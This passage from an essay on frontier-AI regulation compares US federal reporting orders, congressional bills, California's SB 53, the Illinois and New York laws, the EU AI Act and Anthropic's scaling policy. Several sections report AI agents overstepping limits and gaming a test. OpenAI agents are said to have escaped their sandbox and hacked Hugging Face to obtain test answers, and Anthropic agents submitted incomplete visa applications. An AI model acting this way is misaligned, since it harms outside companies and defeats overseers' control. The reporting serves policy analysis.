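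The rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. By 15 April, for example, a company would have to email the department about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it planned to start before 15 October. Officials would learn of a run between three and six months before it began, provided the company planned that far ahead. They would send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days, and could ask for clarifications within another seven. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

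The department also changed the definition of a cluster so that the machines no longer had to be in one data centre. Several buildings with fast enough connections between them could count as one cluster, but the minimum connection speed rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The definition of training included later adjustments as well as pre-training, unlike the narrower count that Heim and Koessler preferred. Models trained on biological data would get a separate survey.

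The department expected reporting to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The main objections were therefore not about the time required. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the rule's reliance on compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

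The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the next president took office. In mid-November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

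### A production law used for safety reports

A president can order companies to do something only if a statute gives him the power. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs. Section 705 allows him to demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to administer the act, and expressly covers studies of whether industry can support national defence.

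In the proposed rule, the Commerce Department explained how AI fits this purpose. Makers of aircraft, tanks and security software already use AI and will need more capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore needs to know which American companies can build such models, whether the models are reliable enough for military use, and whether an adversary could steal or disable them. The department argued that reports on dangerous capabilities belong in the same study because the government may have to invest in defences against enemies who use AI to make weapons.

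The argument is strongest for questions about supply, such as how many companies own large clusters. A permanent duty to report whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself is harder to justify as a study of industrial capacity. Congress wrote the act to secure production, and on a narrow reading the department was using it to supervise the safety of products that the armed forces might never buy. In the department's favour, the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and section 705 largely lets the president decide what information is necessary. The order ended before a court had to choose between these readings.

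Even on the broad reading, section 705 is a power to collect information. It could support a reporting stage without new legislation from Congress, and perhaps inspections, but officials who found an alarming test result in a company's report would have needed another law to delay the model or require safeguards. Section 705 therefore could not support the stages that were supposed to follow.

Relying on an executive order also made the first stage easy to end, because a president can revoke one with a signature. A finished regulation is harder to undo, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before repealing it. A statute is the hardest to undo, since repealing it takes a vote of both houses of Congress. If the Commerce Department had finished its rule in 2024, the new administration would probably have needed months to remove it.

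Trump's revocation left Section 705 of the Defense Production Act in place, however, so a president who wanted the same reports could have sent out the same survey again. The Act allowed the government to collect the information but did not require it to, so the reporting duty lasted only as long as the president wanted it.

The new administration was still open to a reporting requirement. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could prevent states from requiring more, so a light first stage might also become the upper limit on what developers must report.

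### Voluntary access to unreleased models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which concerns models that are good at breaking into computer systems. He had withdrawn an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The final order reduced the maximum to 30 days.

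*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up the arrangement. They first had to devise a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether their model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. These partners, such as operators of power grids or banks, get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

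Unlike the 2023 duty, the new test covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would not become a covered model. But officials can now examine the model itself, which is much better evidence than a company's description of its own tests.

The order also rules out its use as the basis for a compulsory licence or approval before release, so a developer that refuses access breaks no rule in the order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order could have created a compulsory scheme only under powers that Congress had already granted. The administration could use the Defense Production Act, but otherwise it has to make cooperation attractive, for instance by letting companies advertise that their models have been through the review.

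### How voluntary the reviews are

The framework was due at the beginning of August, and the White House decided to keep it secret. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release and that some tests have to be secret. She objects that developers cannot predict whether the government will want to review a model, how long a review may take or what they can do if they disagree with the result. She points out that export controls on encryption long relied on published key lengths, so companies knew which products the rules covered even though the government kept its assessment methods classified.

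Two events in the first eight weeks after the order made observers doubt that companies were free to refuse. The government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved organisations for two weeks. By August, about 100 organisations had this kind of early access, under unpublished criteria. De Mooy concluded that companies were probably cooperating because resisting would hurt them more. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was "truly voluntary" among the open questions.

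The shutdown rested on a different law, and a company could face such an order even if it had cooperated, so it does not prove that the government punishes companies for refusing a review. But a developer has a reason to cooperate if it merely thinks that refusing makes a shutdown more likely. Suppose it earns $10 million a day from its existing models and expects a new one to add $1 million a day. Delaying the new model for the full 30 days would cost $30 million, while a 19-day shutdown of the existing models would cost $190 million. Accepting the review is cheaper if refusing it raises the chance of a shutdown by more than about 16 percentage points. Most companies can therefore feel that they have little choice even when a scheme is legally voluntary.

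Informal pressure has disadvantages for the government too. It works best on companies with a lot of business to lose, and it depends on officials willing to use it. Companies and customers also can't plan for it. De Mooy notes that businesses relying on Anthropic's models lost access without warning and had no published procedure they could use to predict when it would return.

### Bills in Congress

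Several bills introduced in 2026 would give the government the legal authority that both orders lacked. Of these, Senator Mark Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, or Secure AI Act, would give it the most access to models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, along with the parameters and software needed to run it. The bill defines covered models by what they can do, and a board based at NIST would design the tests to determine which models qualify. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public register.

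The NSA would share advice based on its tests, but a developer could ignore it and release the model on the planned date, even if testing was unfinished. The bill therefore requires outside testing but does not reach the stage at which duties depend on the findings. After a warning and seven days to comply, a company that still refused access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, less than half the chip cost of the 90-day training run in the earlier example, so a rich developer in a hurry might decide to pay.

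The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would instead use the 10²⁶ FLOP compute threshold from Biden's order. De Mooy describes the act as combining public disclosure with independent audits and security testing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large frontier developers to test their models, among other duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026).

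Other proposals concern incidents during or after development. In September CNA reported that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. A publicly traded company has four business days to disclose a cyberattack that matters to investors, and state laws require notice when private data leaks. But a developer that finds its model trying to escape human control during testing may have no duty to tell anyone. One bill would require companies to report such behaviour. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department pass reports of serious incidents to congressional leaders, and a Senate proposal would let the Commerce secretary demand evidence that a company had taken reasonable precautions.

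None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. In July, King & Spalding judged that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The next Congress will be more favourable to regulation, but the president can veto its bills. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counted in December 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November elections. If they all voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to stop. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, thinks a bill could probably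 get 60 votes in the Senate, but that an override would be very hard unless Congress weakened the bill. He sees signs that compulsory incident reporting, the lightest of these duties, might win enough support in both parties, which would make it the most likely to pass.

### Clayton's task force

The administration has meanwhile been working on its own reporting system. On 4 October 2026 Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

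At that meeting the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and the control of models. They assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of hacks and other failures. They did not discuss new laws or rules, but their leaders publicly warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

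Two days later Clayton went further, explaining why the group was considering compulsory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that he cited an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents, during tests between May and August, had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He has not identified a law that would allow the government to require such reports. In an interview before his appointment, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. Those laws let the government or an injured person act after a company has misled or hurt someone, but they do not require a company to report a worrying test result.

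The group's later work has relied on the same mix of promises and existing law. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promise, but the accord carries no legal penalty.

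### Whether reporting prepared the next stage

Biden's order left behind some of the knowledge and institutions that a light first stage is supposed to build. Its 10²⁶ threshold survives in the Great American AI Act and in California's law, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, grew out of an institute founded soon after the order. But the companies' filings were secret, so members of Congress could not use them to argue for stronger rules. The order also contained no trigger for a stricter stage and only required the department to keep the thresholds up to date.

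Trump's order came more than 16 months after the revocation and used a different measure, so the earlier reports could not show which models it would cover. Incidents have influenced the debate more than reports have. CNA traced Congress's discussion of stronger controls to July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scholefield and colleagues wanted incident reporting to begin before such harm occurred, but the United States had no system for it, and lawmakers had to rely on what companies and outside researchers chose to publish.

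The voluntary reviews could do more to prepare for a compulsory stage. The NSA is gaining practice in testing unreleased models, and Warner's bill would give it 21 days with them. A developer that already allows 30 days would lose little. The agency would still need new tests, because the bill also covers dangers other than cyberattacks. Congress would have little evidence of how the voluntary scheme had worked when it voted on the bill. Soon after the June order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It could do this without revealing the technical findings.

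## California and the European Union: laws that begin with disclosure

California and the European Union have written their first stages into statutes, which no leader can revoke alone. Both use training compute to decide which developers must disclose information. The European Union set the dates of its later stages in the same law, whereas American state legislatures have added stages by passing further laws.

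### From safety duties to disclosure in California

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties from the start. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, frontier developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outsiders to audit their safety practices every year, and keep a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the bill would also have clarified developers' legal liability for harm.

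Both houses of the legislature passed the bill over industry opposition. Critics feared that it would discourage innovation and the open publication of models. Eight California members of Congress called the dangers "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, he considered it well-intentioned but not the best way to protect the public.

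Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In its June 2025 report, the group warned that AI could do irreversible harm and that the opportunity to write effective rules might not last. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. It omitted SB 1047's audits and kill switch. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

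### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training of the same model counts toward the total, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on improving the model passes the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

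A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

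The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The company chooses its own policies on these matters, but it breaks the law if it does not follow them. It may change the framework if it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes a developer's promises enforceable, but a developer can limit its obligations by promising less.

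When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the original for five years.

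Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a rule that applied only at release would miss some of the risk. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

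All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, or that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with about $78 million for the chips in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. A developer may care more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

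The law also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. An employee may therefore be free to report something that the company does not have to report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings about such dangers.

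SB 53 contains no trigger for audits or limits. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

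### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and state officials had to decide whether SB 53 covered the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it may not have. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour to test how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

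The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena found the first two elements arguable. The agents had used stolen answers, but public accounts left unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The attack happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.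 The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish, because the attack fell far short of causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

At a hearing on 10 August, a senior Cal OES official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, since an agency receiving reports of every software fault could miss the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena had argued in July that states could ask for brief reports on a wider range of incidents, because these would place little burden on companies, and could let companies file the less urgent ones periodically. They also objected that officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether it shows greater risk, until they have the information a report should provide.

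Even under a broader definition, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. Officials would not have learned how secure the test environment was, when OpenAI first noticed a problem or whether it had seen warning signs. The public learned more from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, but OpenAI limited its scope. The investigators examined 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well it had responded.

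Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argued more cautiously that the state could have started setting up audits and requiring precautions earlier. An auditor might have noticed the weak test environment, depending on what the auditor was allowed to inspect. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now agreed that SB 53 needed strengthening. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted a requirement that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

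### SB 53 after a year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should put SB 53 into practice. It starts from the dilemma that rules written too early may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and then checks their claims.

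The study concluded that SB 53 was a critical first step and that more should follow. It found that the risks had gone from hypothetical to documented in the year since the law passed, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. California still had to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to identify the incident reports that need urgent attention. The study also called for stronger outside evaluation, fuller incident reporting and a response to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

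Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the study's writers, helped lead the group that recommended the approach in 2025 and has since joined Anthropic, so the study is partly an assessment of the policy by people who helped design it. The verification in "trust but verify" is also still weak. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

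National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that Cal OES must start publishing yearly summaries of incidents, without company names, by 1 January 2027, and that the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. But if companies can leave out attacks like the one on Hugging Face, a short summary from Cal OES will not show that few dangerous events occurred.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has meanwhile turned to older laws. He opened an investigation into the attack, served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) in September, and sued the company on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’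 cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* quoted him as saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents. A court has yet to decide whether these laws apply. If they do, California can already penalise careless testing, but only after the danger has come to light. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so even a subpoena may not bring out the facts quickly.

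### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. But both states define a critical safety incident as California does, so any report that California's definition makes optional is optional in all three states.

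Illinois has gone furthest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

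The Illinois law introduces its duties in two steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that disclosure to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and that the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *new law establishes ai safety and transparency standards* (2026). The delay gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to set up. The audits will begin on the set date even if the first year's reports contain nothing alarming.

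An audit is only as good as the auditor, and California has begun by regulating who may do the work. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set up a register and a system of state recognition for AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two parts:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not assign anyone to a subject for which that person was responsible at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
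- SB 813 lets auditors apply for recognition as independent verification organisations, a higher level of approval. A developer that has an audit may find it easier to limit its liability for harm.

Nine days later Newsom issued an order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger laws within two months, including ways to place auditors permanently inside AI companies. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that the experts would also consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident.

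The experts' proposals, published on 18 November, would take California through most of the remaining stages. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. This cap would limit a kind of research rather than the size of a training run.

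Some of the proposals respond to SB 53's first year. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents instead of 15 days, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and disclosure of the compute developers use to automate AI research. The experts also suggested that the state might choose each developer's auditor. A METR employee had told the California Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they will be invited back.

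None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom will soon hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. But Newsom has already reversed his position on compulsory audits and a kill switch, which he vetoed in 2024 and now promotes. The reversal followed several well-publicised attacks, and SB 53's incident reports provided little evidence for it.

### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

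The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers providers, its term for companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of their training data and give information to companies that build products on their models. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

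A model poses systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause serious, large-scale harm across the Union. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act has no revenue test, so a small company whose model exceeds the threshold has the same duties as a large one.

Besides disclosing information, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safeguards and then follow that description, whereas the European law itself requires providers to reduce risks.

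A provider must notify the Commission, the Union's executive body, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve large amounts of compute well before training, so the Commission, in its guidelines, expects them to estimate the total compute for a training run before the main run begins. A company planning the 90-day, 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example would therefore have to notify the Commission before it had a model to test.

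The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to present evidence that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk even though it passed the threshold. For example, a company that had used a great deal of compute inefficiently might submit test results showing that its model was far behind the best ones. The Commission can reject the argument and keep the duties in place. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider can request a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons.

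The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, capabilities, test results and number of users. A model trained by distillation with little compute could therefore still come under the stricter rules if it proved highly capable. SB 53 gives Californian officials no such discretion, so it does not cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if tests show that the model is dangerous.

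Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, that threshold would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original poses systemic risk and the company cannot find out how much compute went into it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

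The limit of a third of the original compute spares the many small firms that adapt models for their own products. But most adjustments use far less than that, including those that remove a model's safeguards, so someone who made an open-weight model more dangerous in this way would probably stay well below the limit too. The original provider would still have to consider that risk before publishing the model.

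### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, researchers and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

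Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs can show compliance by following the Code, while one that refuses must show it by other adequate means. That may be slower and less predictable, which gives companies a reason to sign.

Under the safety and security chapter, signatories adopt a framework much like California's. They examine four dangers in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also promise not to continue developing or selling a model if its risk is higher than a level they set in advance. Each company has to justify its chosen level to the Commission's AI Office and send the office a report on the model before release.

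The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline applies to a cyberattack by the company's own model. The attack on Hugging Face seems to qualify, but it involved an unreleased model, and the Act may not cover models that are not yet on the market.

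### Dates and enforcement

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them during the first year. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a few weeks before that period ended. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, and it has done so. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and a company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act therefore lets the Commission move from requesting information to auditing models and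 imposing duties based on its findings, without a new law.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. Refusing to cooperate can therefore be expensive even for a rich developer.

Other parts of the Act have fallen behind schedule. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models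 still began on schedule.

### One law or several

The two approaches produce overlapping timetables:

| Date | American states | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect in California | |
| August 2026 | | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| January 2027 | RAISE and the first Illinois duties take effect; California's first incident summary is due | |
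| August 2027 | | Duties begin for older general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | | Postponed rules begin for high-risk uses |
| January 2028 | Frameworks and annual audits begin in Illinois | |
| August 2028 | | Postponed rules begin for AI in regulated products |
| January 2029 | Registration of auditors in California, under the law's original deadline | |

The European law gives firms more certainty than SB 53 about future obligations. A company reading it in 2024 could see that it would face inspections and fines two years later. When SB 53 took effect, the same company could not have known that Illinois would require audits from 2028 or that California's governor would ask for shutdown powers. The Omnibus has shown, however, that dates in the European law can change. The European law also gives firms less certainty about which models it covers, because the Commission can designate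 a model below the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer can determine whether it is covered from its compute records and accounts.

The American states have reduced some of the uncertainty by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since a large developer will offer its models in all three states. One set of procedures can meet most of the requirements. But the strictest state effectively sets the standard for the others, and companies have to follow several legislatures to know what that standard will be.

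A stage that still needs a new law is easy to stop. In California, one governor's veto removed audits and the kill switch from the state's plans for two years. The EU's stages are already in one law, so opponents need an amendment, which the Commission must propose and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve. The high-risk rules show that opponents can get one, at least where preparations are visibly late. A single amendment can also delay several stages at once.

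Once passed, state laws are harder to remove, because repealing California's would leave New York's and Illinois's in place. But Congress could override all three with one statute, and under its own terms SB 53 yields to federal law. Trump's December 2025 order seeks a uniform national policy, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes it as a threat to SB 53. Wiener objected that the administration was asking states not to regulate while doing nothing itself, and suggested SB 53 as the national standard.

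The regulators also learn different things. The AI Office can hear about a large model before training starts, receive the developer's risk report before release and ask for more if the report is vague. Cal OES learns about incidents and internal use, but it has to rely on whatever summary the company sends. Those quarterly summaries could still include information that the AI Office does not routinely receive, because the European duties mainly concern models that are on the market or on their way there and may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

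The public can read developers' frameworks and release reports under SB 53, whereas much of what the AI Office receives is confidential. Neither regulator has all the information, and secrecy rules make it harder to combine what they know. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that have agreed to protect it. They also criticise state laws that prevent officials from passing on reports about internal use. Under such laws, the federal government may never see a report that reveals a threat to national security, even though it is usually better placed than the states to judge one.

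## Developers' promises to slow down on conditions

Before laws such as SB 53 required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, some developers promised to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic has the longest record of making and changing such a promise, because it has published every version of its policy since 2023.

### Safeguards or a pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was based on what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because Anthropic did not know what much later models would need.

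A developer that follows such rules has to stop if its models improve faster than its safeguards. PC Gamer quoted the original policy's acknowledgement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

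The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It responded partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that staff would not rush the tests. The change may have been sensible, but it eased a requirement Anthropic had missed, and Anthropic needed nobody else's consent to make it.

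### Version 3.0

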